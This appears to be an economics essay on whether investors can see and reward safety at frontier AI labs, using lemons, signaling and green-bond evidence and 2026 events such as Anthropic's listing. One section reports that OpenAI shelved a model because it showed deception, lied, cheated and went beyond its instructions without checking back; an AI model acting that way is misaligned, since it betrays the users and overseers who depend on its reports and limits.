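Suppose a lab wants to raise 20 for a project that will be worth a little more than 20. Investors think the lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, so they value the existing business at 97 and ask for 20/117, or about 17%, of the enlarged company. If the lab is careful, the enlarged company is worth at least 119 and this stake is worth about 20.34, so the existing shareholders lose 0.34 by selling too cheaply. A careful lab will therefore issue shares only if the project is worth more than 20.34, whereas a careless lab gains from the sale. If the project is worth only 20.2, careful labs won't issue shares, and investors are right to treat a share issue as a sign that the lab is careless.

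Even if investors were sure that a careful lab was careless, the lab would lose only about 0.69, or roughly 3.5% of the 20 it raised. Any project that adds more than 0.69 is worth funding on those terms. A lab that expects its next model to earn far more than it costs will therefore issue shares no matter how unsafe investors think it is.

A company that follows Myers and Majluf's logic uses its own cash first, then borrows, and sells shares last. Lenders depend less on the company's hidden quality because they receive a fixed repayment unless it fails. Some of Anthropic's funding seems to fit this pattern. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analysis of company filings, Amazon put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, and also provides a credit facility. A separate vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35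 billion of debt, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most of it. But chips are convenient collateral, and suppliers like to finance their customers, so these deals would make sense even if investors knew everything about Anthropic's safety.

Anthropic's listing is a hard case for the theory. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell more shares. A company with that much cash and no good use for more would look as if it were selling because the price was high. Yet investors were not deterred, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Compton 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*). Investors could explain the sale by Anthropic's need for cash, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion.

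### Can a careful lab afford to withdraw?

In the hidden-type calculation, careful owners refuse a price they consider too low. Few frontier labs could do this for long. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). At that rate, a $20 billion funding round lasts a little over five months. A lab spending this quickly will not refuse an offer of 97 for shares worth 99.

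If careful owners cannot withdraw, they sell at the average price and accept the loss of 2. The lemons problem then takes effect more slowly. Careful staff and good habits last for a while without further reward, but owners who expect the same price as their careless rivals have little reason to pay for more precautions. The labs stay in the market but take less care, so the problem changes from hidden type to hidden effort.

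Some safety testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time to study models before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This suggests that developers are under pressure to take less care, but investors' ignorance may have little to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Askell and colleagues described the same race to the bottom, in which one company cuts its safety spending to get ahead and the others follow to keep their places. This race can happen even if investors are fully informed about each company's safety.

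The two explanations predict somewhat different cuts. In a race, a lab would probably cut whatever takes the most time, including precautions that everyone can see. If the problem is that investors can't tell how careful a lab is, the lab would probably cut hidden precautions first and keep the visible ones. Shorter outside testing is a visible cut, because the testers notice it and can complain to journalists, so this evidence fits a race better.

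A lab can also underinvest in safety because others receive part of the benefit without fully paying for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this problem for a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may invest too little in safety, but competition among the firms generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Competition can therefore raise or lower spending on safety, depending on whether customers can see and reward the result.

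### How much of the price depends on safety?

In the example, a careful lab is worth about 4% more than a careless one. Other news often moves a real lab's price by at least that much. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% after it reported revenue growth of "only" 45% in three months. Inquisitr reported that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day of trading.

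An analyst scorecard from PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, provides similar evidence because it does not rate safety separately. In June 2026, PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10. Revenue quality counts for 25% of the score, independence in computing for 15%, and capital efficiency, governance and the durability of the company's competitive advantage for 20% each. A serious incident would presumably hurt revenue, and governance may cover some of what keeps a lab careful, but spending on precautions could lower the score for capital efficiency.

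OpenAI's funding troubles show that investors do react when they can't see inside a lab. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still struggled to fill it. Investors complained that its finances were opaque and that it was spending too fast. A general fall in AI shares made raising the money harder. The investors' complaints were about money, which we would expect under the lemons argument if they have given up on judging safety, but also if they never gave safety much thought.

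At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, even 4% is $60 billion, which would pay for a great many precautions. But each investor has only a modest reason to find out which labs are careful. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and a fund considers buying $1 billion of its shares at the average price of 97. If the fund could learn which it was and buy only when the lab was careful, it would gain about $10 million on average. A private investor with $1,000 would gain about $10, which is too little to justify the effort.

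### Founders who want safety for its own sake

The calculations so far assume that owners care only about money. Askell and colleagues made a similar assumption as a worst case, though they did not find it plausible. They warned that treating companies as driven purely by profit can make them that way.

Anthropic's founders say they have other motives. Before the first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being "obsessed" with it. The founders can also act on these motives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the special share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on most matters carries no claim on profits. They can therefore sell or give away their ordinary shares without losing control, and ordinary shareholders cannot vote them out for spending too much on precautions.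 The same arrangement would protect them if they stopped caring about safety. They have pledged to give away most of their equity, but they still have a reason to want a high share price, since it would make the gift larger.

Founders who value care at more than 3 for its own sake will pay for it even if investors don't. This keeps the price from falling to 95 but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose investors know that half of all labs have such founders, but not which labs they are. Every lab then sells for 97. The careful founders keep 94 after paying for their precautions, while the careless owners keep the full 97, including 2 that comes from the careful founders' precautions.

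Over time, the careful lab also has less to spend on computing power and staff than its rivals. It is uncertain how much of this disadvantage its founders will accept. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Sincere founders can make a lab more careful than the market rewards, but probably only up to the point where care threatens the lab's ability to compete.

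### Investors who know more

Akerlof had already noticed that some suppliers of capital know more than others. Large banks in India's central cities lent at 6 to 10%, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. Akerlof argued that an outsider who borrowed from the banks and lent in the villages would lose money despite the gap in rates, because only the moneylender knew whom to trust and the outsider would attract the worst borrowers.

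Large investors in AI labs may have some of the moneylender's advantage. For example, a cloud company that runs a lab's models sees more of the lab's operations than a pension fund does. If such investors can recognize a careful lab, the third premise fails for the investors with the most money to spend.

The lab may gain less from an informed investor than one would expect. In the hidden-type example at q = 50%, other investors offer 97 and careful owners won't accept less than 98. An informed investor with no rival can buy a lab worth 99 for just over 98 and keep nearly all of the gain from the sale. Only competition between two or more informed investors would push the price up to 99. Akerlof's merchants, who can recognize a good car, similarly profit from the gap between what buyers would pay and what sellers would accept.

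If informed investors buy the careful labs, the remaining labs are mostly careless, and other investors should offer no more than about 95 for them. An investor who sees a well-informed fund decline to invest in a lab has a reason to lower its own offer, though the fund may have declined for reasons unrelated to safety.

It is also unclear how much even the largest investors know about a lab's precautions. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic, for example, becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon must know a great deal about Anthropic's chip use, but it can learn little from that about how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

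## What investors would pay for if they could see safety

If every investor could see exactly how careful each lab was, the premium for care in the worked example would equal the shareholders' loss from an incident times 8 percentage points, the amount by which care lowers the chance of one. At a loss of $50 billion, the premium is $4 billion, which more than covers the $3 billion cost of care. At a loss of $30 billion, the premium is only $2.4 billion, and the owners would rather save the $3 billion. Below the break-even loss of $37.5 billion, even perfect information gives them no financial reason to take care.

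### Harm to other people

This calculation leaves out any harm that the lab never pays for, however large, which economists call an externality. For example, an incident might also do $1 trillion of damage to people who cannot recover anything from the lab, perhaps because nobody can prove which model an attacker used.

| Shareholders' loss | Unpaid harm to others | Premium if investors see everything | Do the owners pay 3 for care? | Expected benefit of care to everyone |
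|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4 | Yes | 84 |
| 30 | 0 | 2.4 | No | 2.4 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.4 | No | 82.4 |

Suppose an incident costs shareholders 30. If it hurts nobody else, skipping care is the right decision, because care costs more than it is worth to anyone. If it also does 1,000 of damage to others, skipping care is a disaster for society, and better disclosure would not help because investors already know everything.

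Outsiders do better if an incident costs the shareholders 50, because the shareholders then take care for their own sake, which also spares outsiders an expected loss of 80. Solving the information problem could therefore protect outsiders a great deal, but only as a by-product. The shareholders would not spend another 2 to cut the careful lab's risk from 2% to 1%, because they would gain only 0.5, even though outsiders would gain 10.

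A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies bears some of the harm a lab does to others, because an attack on banks or hospitals lowers the value of its other holdings. The fund would therefore like the lab to be careful, but it has no reason to pay more for the lab's shares, because its other holdings lose just as much value whether or not it owns shares in the lab. To make the lab more careful, it would have to use its votes or its influence, and at Anthropic the founders hold most of the votes.

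### Losses too large to have a price

Making the lab pay for all the harm it causes would help only up to a point. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the lab in the example is worth 100 and a court orders it to pay 1,000, the shareholders lose 100 and the victims go without the rest. The premium for care therefore cannot exceed 8, although care is worth 80 to society. A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a larger bill no longer deters it.

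Limited liability also removes the reward for making the worst outcomes less bad. A precaution that cut the cost of a disaster from 10,000 to 100 would save the public 9,900 but save the shareholders nothing, since either disaster would wipe them out. Shareholders in larger labs have more to lose. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, they could lose fifteen times as much as those in the example, so a rule that made the company pay would deter a much wider range of accidents.

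No company is large enough to cover the damage in the very worst cases. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) calls these cases an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because few if any of those responsible could be held to account afterwards. Governments usually step in when losses are too big for private insurers, but Trout notes that governments are also judgment-proof against a risk to human existence. Trout therefore proposes charging developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk.

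A disaster that ended markets would have almost no effect on which shares an investor chose. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone dies next year. The careful lab, the careless lab and a government bond would all be worthless in that event, so the choice between them depends only on what they are worth if people survive. In that case the careful lab is still worth 99 and the careless one 95.

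The same logic appears in a formal model of AI share prices. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, had AI agents write the whole paper except for its preface. In the model, a sudden leap in AI (a "singularity") happens each period with probability p and kills everyone in a fraction ξ of cases. The price of a share depends on the expression

(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ)V,

where V reflects how much the share pays after a leap that people survive, and how badly investors need the money then. The remaining probability, pξ, has no term of its own because there are no dividends in that case and nobody to spend them. Extinction risk lowers share prices in general, much as a higher interest rate would. It also narrows the gap between AI shares and others, since it removes some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid best.

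This makes market prices a very poor guide to how much a society should spend on preventing such a disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner may be willing to give up a substantial fraction of all consumption to avoid extinction, even when the risk looks almost negligible. The planner considers everything that people would lose, not just the payouts that matter to someone buying shares.

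According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Two months later, investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. They may have thought the researcher was wrong, but they could have paid the same price even if they had agreed.

### When everyone can see and labs still do too little

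A lab can also underinvest in safety because its customers keep part of the benefit, even when nothing about quality is hidden. Tsoy models this with a provider and the firms that build on its language model. Suppose the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses money and the provider does not. The provider can charge a higher fee for access to a safer model, but it has to bargain over that fee, so the agencies keep some of the gain.

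In the simplest case, where agencies pay a flat subscription, the provider's share of the benefit equals its bargaining power. In the worked example, a provider with half the bargaining power would receive 2 from precautions worth 4 to its customers, so it would not spend 3 on them. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone. The model leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only errors that more training data can reduce.

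Competition between labs creates a different problem, which concerns the timing of a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, start with a single developer whose technology may be unsafe. They set the profit from a safe release at 1. Consumers gain a further C, while an unsafe release does harm D to society, of which the developer pays L. The developer's choice matches society's only if

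L = D / (1 + C).

Suppose C is 2 and D is 300. The developer receives a third of the benefit, so it should pay a third of the harm, which is 100. In a one-period version of the model, it would then release the technology only if the chance of it being unsafe were below 1 in 101, which is also the right threshold for society. If it had to pay only 10, it would accept any chance below 1 in 11. The developer may not be able to pay 100, however, since that is 100 times its profit from a release.

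Two developers can end up in a race even if testing is perfect. Suppose the market is worth 1, each technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other, and an unsafe release costs its developer 10. Releasing immediately earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average. If both developers wait and test, they can release only what is safe and expect to earn 0.495 each. But if both technologies turn out to be safe, which happens 81% of the time, whoever releases first keeps more than half of the market.

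| First mover's later market share | Gain from being first | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.08 | Each releases at once only if it expects the other to |
| 70% | 0.16 | Both release at once, whatever the other does |

When both developers rush, each expects to earn 0.445, instead of 0.495 if both wait. Their investors would be better off if both waited, but an investor who owned only one of them would not want it to wait alone. Choi and colleagues also find the opposite distortion. If tests are unreliable and the two technologies are very similar, each developer may hold back in the hope that the other will release first and reveal the dangers.

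Perfect information about safety would solve the lemons problem, but not several others. A lab could earn back what it spends on protecting its own shareholders, up to the value of the company. It would still have too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders, to provide safety benefits it can't charge customers for, or to wait while a rival moves ahead.

### Three sources of a safety premium

Informed investors could pay more for a careful lab because they expect higher profits, see less risk, or like owning a safe company. Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2019), in *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium*, analyze the last two reasons for environmentally friendly ("green") companies. Their model also includes possible shifts in customer demand toward green products.

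In the worked example, investors would pay more for a careful lab only because they expect it to earn higher profits. A careful lab has fewer incidents and lawsuits, and it may win customers, such as banks and hospitals, that cannot tolerate an accident. Investors would pay for these profits even if they did not care about safety for its own sake.

Lower risk raises a lab's value by reducing the return that investors require. If a lab earns $10 billion a year forever and investors require 10%, they value it at $100 billion. If they accept 9.9% because it seems less risky, the value rises to about $101 billion. Each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of reduction adds about $0.1 billion, so the required return would have to fall by about 29 basis points to cover the $3 billion cost of care. A fast-growing lab would need a smaller reduction, because more of its value comes from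 distant profits.

The return investors require from a company depends on when it does badly. In the model of Pástor and colleagues, polluting companies lose value when the climate worsens unexpectedly, which is when losses hurt investors most. Green shares hold up better, so investors accept a lower return on them. A careful AI lab would have the same advantage if serious incidents tended to coincide with a general slump. If incidents are unrelated to the rest of the economy, investors with many holdings can mostly ignore the risk.

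Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihood to AI, as they do in Chen's model. In that model, a 1% chance of a singularity is enough to make the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly twice that of other shares. These investors want the lab most likely to profit from a leap in AI, even though that lab may be careless about safety.

The third source, taste, is the only one that could put a price on harm to others. Suppose investors valued each dollar of that harm at w dollars. The premium would then be 0.08 × (L + wH), where L is the shareholders' loss and H is the harm to others. With L at 30 and H at 1,000, the premium would exceed the cost of care if w were above 0.0075, which means investors would need to value a dollar of harm to others at just over three-quarters of a cent.

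That calculation assumes that investors like a share more the more harm its owner prevents. In the model of Pástor and colleagues, investors enjoy holding a green share in proportion to how green the company is. An investor who cared only about consequences might not value the share this way, because buying a few existing shares doesn't change how the lab behaves. But if many people enjoy owning green shares, their combined demand raises the price, which gives managers who care only about the share price a reason to make the company greener.

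Investors' tastes can have a sizeable effect on prices without costing those investors much. Pástor and colleagues give an example in which some investors would give up to 4 percentage points of return to hold the portfolio they prefer. They actually give up at most 2, because their own buying moves the whole market toward the companies they like.

Past returns are a poor measure of what investors would pay for safety. If investors' taste for green companies grows unexpectedly, green shares rise and look like the better investment, even though buyers at the new price should expect lower returns. A rise in a careful lab's shares could likewise reflect a new taste for safety, better profit forecasts or something else.

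### What happened when funds got sustainability ratings

Sustainable investing offers a test of how ordinary investors respond when companies' conduct becomes easier to see. In March 2016 the research company Morningstar began rating more than 20,000 mutual funds, with over $8 trillion in assets, on the sustainability of their holdings. It gave five globes to the best 10% of funds in each category and one globe to the worst 10%. The underlying information was already public, but few investors would have gone to the trouble of collecting it.

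*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) compares flows into funds before and after they received sustainability ratings of one to five globes. Flows were similar across the funds before the ratings appeared. Over the next 11 months, five-globe funds took in about 4% of their size and one-globe funds lost about 6%. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings moved $24 to $32 billion into five-globe funds and $12 to $15 billion out of one-globe funds. They found no significant difference in flows for funds with two, three or four globes.

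Investors reacted to the number of globes and largely ignored the more detailed scores Morningstar published alongside them. This is evidence against the idea that they would pay in proportion to the harm a company prevents. If investors treated AI labs the same way, a lab would have good reason to reach the top grade but little reason to improve safety further.

Hartzmark and Sussman then asked business students and online workers what they expected from the funds. Both groups expected five-globe funds to earn more and carry less risk. Participants who considered environmental or social factors also put more into these funds than their financial expectations could explain, so taste seemed to play some part. Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that high-rated funds actually performed better, though they had only 11 months of data.

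Later evidence on the same ratings suggests that expected profit mattered more to investors than a taste for sustainability. Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2023), in *Sustainability or Performance?*, found that funds close to gaining or losing a globe bought sustainable shares to improve their ratings, and that those shares performed badly. Within a year of the ratings' introduction, upgrades and downgrades had stopped affecting how much money investors put in, and fund managers had stopped trying to improve their ratings. Morningstar's star ratings, which measure financial performance, attracted money throughout. Gantchev and colleagues conclude that too few investors in ordinary funds put sustainability ahead of returns, or paid enough attention to rating changes, to have a lasting effect. They also note that investors who choose explicitly sustainable funds do seem willing to give up some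 return.

### What investors pay for a green label

Green bonds come closer to isolating taste. A green bond is an ordinary loan to a company or government, except that the borrower promises to spend the money on environmentally friendly projects. If buyers accept a lower yield (its annual return) than on an otherwise identical bond, the difference is called a "greenium".

American cities often sell green and ordinary bonds on the same day, with the same maturity, credit rating and backing. *Where's the Greenium?* (Larcker and Watts, 2020) compared 640 such pairs. The green bonds yielded 0.45 basis points more on average, which means investors paid slightly less for them. In about 85% of pairs, the yields were identical. Independent certification of the green projects did not raise the bonds' price, and banks charged about 10% more to sell the green bonds.

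The result changed as the market grew. *The Emerging Greenium* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2023) used almost the same method on 1,027 pairs and extended the data to 2022. It too found no greenium up to 2018, but afterwards the green bonds yielded 2.3 basis points less on average. The difference was between 8 and 20 basis points when the green bond and its twin financed different projects. Buyers seem to recognize that the label changes nothing about how the city spends its money if both bonds finance the same project.

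More recent studies disagree about whether any of this lasted:

- Banque de France (2026) finds a pronounced greenium in mid-2020 that faded and was no longer statistically significant by late 2023. Bonds held mainly by private individuals account for the trend.
- Wollny, Derwall and colleagues (2025), in *The Reversal of the Green Bond Premium*, compare corporate bonds from the same issuers between 2020 and 2024, and find that the greenium disappeared and then reversed.
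- Pianeselli (2026) finds a premium of 16 basis points for the green label alone when bonds are first sold, and reports that buyers also consider the issuer's environmental score and the soundness of the project.
- Panizza, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Sovereign Greenium*, describe the effect on the price of government bonds as small.

Much of the disagreement comes from method. According to Li and colleagues, the same municipal bonds show no greenium if researchers compare exact pairs, but one of 7 basis points if they use a common statistical adjustment. In *The Green Bond Premium*, Bauckloh and Kirsch (2026) dealt with this by running the analysis in more than 500,000 ways, and found that green bonds yielded 2.59 basis points less than conventional bonds on average.

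For the $100 billion lab in the example, cutting the required return by 2.59 basis points would be worth about $0.26 billion, and cutting it by 16 basis points would be worth about $1.6 billion. Neither would cover the $3 billion cost of care. Applying bond yields to a whole company is crude, but it suggests that investors' tastes alone would fund only fairly cheap precautions.

Shareholders have responded more clearly than bond buyers. When listed companies announced a green bond, their shares rose by 0.67% more than expected over two days (Flammer, 2020), or $670 million for a company worth $100 billion. *Corporate Green Bonds* (Flammer, 2021) reports a stronger response for first-time issuers and for bonds with independent certification. The companies' environmental ratings later improved and their carbon dioxide emissions fell.

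Flammer interprets the bond as a credible sign of the company's commitment to the environment. Shareholders may have expected a greener company to be more profitable, or they may simply have liked it better. The bonds may not have caused the later improvement, since companies that already planned to cut their emissions had the most reason to issue them. Even so, investors learned something true from the label about what the company would do next.

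### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

The fund ratings are probably the closest parallel to a public safety grade for AI labs. They reached the same kinds of savers who can now buy a lab's shares through a broker or a retirement plan. A simple grade could move a lot of money quickly, but the effect might not last if investors came to think safer labs earned less.

The green bond studies are less informative about the total premium for safety. They compare bonds with the same issuer and credit risk to remove any difference in expected profit. At an AI lab, safety and profit are harder to separate, because an incident can cost shareholders a lot of money. So even if the greenium were zero, the safety premium in the worked example could still be 4, all of it from higher expected profits.

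Environmental performance is also easier to measure than AI safety. Outsiders can estimate a factory's emissions, and Flammer could check whether they fell. Even so, professional raters often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings of the same companies, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. More than half of the disagreement arose because the raters measured the same thing in different ways. Raters of AI labs would have to agree on how to measure the chance of an event that may never have happened, so their grades could easily diverge more.

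Investors also have fewer alternatives among AI labs than among funds. Someone who left a one-globe fund in 2016 could choose a five-globe fund in the same category and keep much the same kind of investment. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so avoiding one means giving up a noticeable part of the industry's possible gains. Investors who object to frontier AI altogether would avoid careful and careless labs alike, which would raise the cost of capital for both without rewarding care.

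## Costly signals: what a careless lab would not copy

Investors cannot see how carefully a lab tests its models, but they can see it cancel a product or turn down a contract. They may infer that the lab is careful if a careless lab would have found the same step too expensive. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that informs buyers because it costs a bad seller more than a good one.

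Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) to explain why employers might pay more for education even if it makes nobody better at the job. Suppose some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y but the more productive ones only y/2, perhaps because they learn faster. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises either kind of worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't study if y* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if y* is below 2. At any level in between, employers are right about who is productive. This is a separating outcome, in which workers' choices reveal which kind they are. If everyone studied, or nobody did, the outcome would be pooling, and employers would learn nothing.

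Signals can be very wasteful. If half the workers are of each kind, employers who ignored education would pay everyone 1.5. With y* at 1.5, the educated workers earn 2 but spend 0.75 on education, which leaves them 1.25, and the others earn 1. Both groups are worse off than if employers ignored education.

A high cost alone does not make a signal credible. If education cost all workers the same, less productive workers would study whenever more productive ones did, and employers could not use it to tell them apart. Likewise, investors cannot judge a lab's safety from a grand headquarters, because it costs a careless lab as much as a careful one.

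### The price of being believed

In the worked example, investors pay 99 for a lab they believe is careful and 95 for one they believe is careless. A careless lab gains 4 by passing as careful, so a signal deters copying only if it would cost a careless lab at least 4. A lab that is already careful will pay up to 4 to be recognized if investors would otherwise take it for careless.

A lab that is still deciding whether to take care has less to spend on a signal, because it must pay for both care and the signal out of the same 4. Care costs 3, which leaves at most 1 for the signal. A signal that persuades labs to take care must therefore cost a careless lab at least four times as much as it costs a careful one.

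| How many times more the signal costs a careless lab | Cost to a careful lab, if it costs a careless lab 4 | Kept by a lab that was already careful | Kept by a lab that becomes careful | Kept by a lab that does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 95 | 92 | 95 |
| 2 | 2 | 97 | 94 | 95 |
| 4 | 1 | 98 | 95 | 95 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 98.5 | 95.5 | 95 |

(The third column leaves out the 3 that the lab has already spent on care.)

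If the signal costs a careless lab twice as much as a careful one, careful labs will use it, and investors will learn which labs are careful. But no careless lab will become careful because of it, since a lab that did would keep 94 instead of 95.

Sorting might still make capital cheaper for careful labs, but the effect is small in the example. A careful lab that raises $20 billion for a new project has to sell 16.8% of the enlarged company if investors recognize it as careful, and 17.1% if they think it is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful labs could even lose from signaling, as workers do in Spence's model. If investors believed that 80% of labs were careful, every lab would sell for $98.2 billion without a signal. If a signal that cost careful labs $2 billion then became customary, they would keep only $97 billion.

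A lab that sells only part of its equity also has less reason to fake a signal. A careless lab that raises $20 billion gains about $0.67 billion by passing as careful, so a signal that costs it that much would deter it.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signaling theory to AI developers. "Beneficence signaling" is anything a developer does, deliberately or not, that conveys that its technology and working methods benefit society. Rosenstock argues that a stated commitment to ethics isn't enough to convey this, because sincere and insincere companies can publish the same principles and nobody can observe their intentions. Signals that are hard to fake work better. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, because a slow gazelle can't leap that high. By contrast, some harmless frogs have the same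 bright colors that poisonous frogs use to warn predators. Rosenstock adds that a signal that is easy to fake can still work if it is costly to send, as long as honest senders can bear the cost.

### Founders who keep their shares

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, studied how founders can signal their company's value by keeping shares in it. Founders know more than investors about what their company is worth. Keeping shares is risky because it ties the founders' wealth to one company, but founders who know that the company is good have more reason to do it. Investors can therefore judge a company partly by how much of it the founders keep. As a result, founders keep more than they would if investors knew as much as they did.

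Suppose again that a lab is worth 1 less to its owners than to investors because of this risk, and that the owners keep a fraction k of it. Careless owners who pose as careful sell the rest at a price of 99 for the whole lab, and what they keep is worth 94 per whole lab to them. They end up with

99(1 − k) + 94k = 99 − 5k.

Owners who pay for care end up with 96 − k if investors believe them. Careless owners who don't pretend to be careful can sell everything for 95.

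| Share the owners keep | Careless owners who pose as careful | Owners who pay for care and are believed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 96 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 75% | 95.25 | 95.25 |
| 80% | 95 | 95.2 |
| 90% | 94.5 | 95.1 |

Owners who keep more than 75% of a lab do better by taking care than by pretending to. Above 80%, owners of a careless lab would rather sell it honestly for 95 than keep that much of it. Keeping shares can therefore meet the stricter condition in the example, because it both separates careful labs from careless ones and gives owners a reason to take care.

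As before, owners who keep more than 75% of the company gain from taking care even if investors think they are careless. Anthropic's founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, far below that level. They may still want to take care, since the company pays for the precautions, but their stake is weak evidence that they take care.

A lockup also bars them from selling their shares for up to 365 days after the listing, although some may become eligible for sale after about 180 days, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Lockups are routine when companies list, so accepting one does little to set a lab apart. A year is also short compared with the time carelessness can take to cause an incident.

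Founders may also keep shares for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. A founder who expects revenue to triple will want to keep them even if the lab takes no precautions. Because safety accounts for only about 4% of the lab's value in the example, a large stake is probably better evidence of the founder's hopes for growth than of the lab's safety.

### Shelving a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

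Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI some revenue. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model promised to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It lost only the extra revenue a better model would have earned until a replacement was ready.

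A careless lab would lose about as much revenue from a delay of the same length, so the delay alone doesn't meet Spence's condition. A rule that labs must hold a model back until it is fixed could meet it. Suppose each month of delay costs $1 billion, and a careful lab needs one month to fix the model while a careless one needs four. The rule costs the careful lab $1 billion and the careless lab $4 billion, which is just enough both to separate them and to make care worthwhile. But this works only if someone outside the lab can check that the model is fixed. OpenAI set its own standard, and a careless lab that did the same could announce after a month that its model had passed.

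A lab might also blame safety for shelving a disappointing product. Gangwar's account of the model's abilities makes this less likely here, but the safety problems were also commercial problems. A business that puts an AI agent in charge of its accounts does not want the agent to lie about its work or exceed its instructions, so a lab that cared only about revenue might have shelved the model too. Investors would learn more if a lab held back a model that satisfied its customers and endangered only other people.

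Even so, the decision may be some evidence that the lab is careful. If careful labs shelve such a model twice as often as careless ones, investors who started at even odds should be 67% confident that a lab that shelves one is careful. In the example, this would add about $0.67 billion to the lab's price. A lab that lost more than that by waiting would need another reason to wait.

It is also hard to know how often labs drop unsafe models. OpenAI confirmed its decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. If labs usually drop these models quietly, investors can't compare their records, and careful labs get little credit.

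### Publishing damaging findings

If labs published everything that went wrong, a careless lab would have more to publish than a careful one. Suppose a careful lab has one near miss a year and a careless lab has five, and each report costs $0.8 billion in lost business. Full publication then costs the careful lab $0.8 billion a year and the careless lab $4 billion, which meets both conditions in the example.

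But a careless lab that found or reported only one near miss in five would pay the same 0.8 as the careful lab and look just as good. Rosenstock points out that companies can also mislead people without saying anything untrue, by emphasizing a measure their product does well on and leaving out related ones it does badly on.

A warning about danger can also advertise what a model can do. Anthropic's report that its models had broken into real companies' systems was embarrassing, but it also showed that the models were good at hacking. Some customers want that ability, for example to test their own defenses. If a warning attracts as much business as it drives away, it costs the lab nothing, and a careless lab will be willing to issue one too.

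Investors can better judge whether a safety disclosure is marketing by asking whether it shows a powerful model or a mistake by the lab. Anthropic's admissions about the eleven-month gap in its filters and the exercises it left out of Mythos 5's training did not make its models look more powerful, so they are harder to dismiss as marketing than a statement that a new model is too dangerous to release.

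Warnings in a prospectus are even less useful as signals, because a company that leaves out a serious risk invites lawsuits from shareholders.

### Refusing a customer's terms

In early 2026 investors had a rare chance to watch a lab refuse a powerful customer when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". It refused on February 26. The following week Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered it removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

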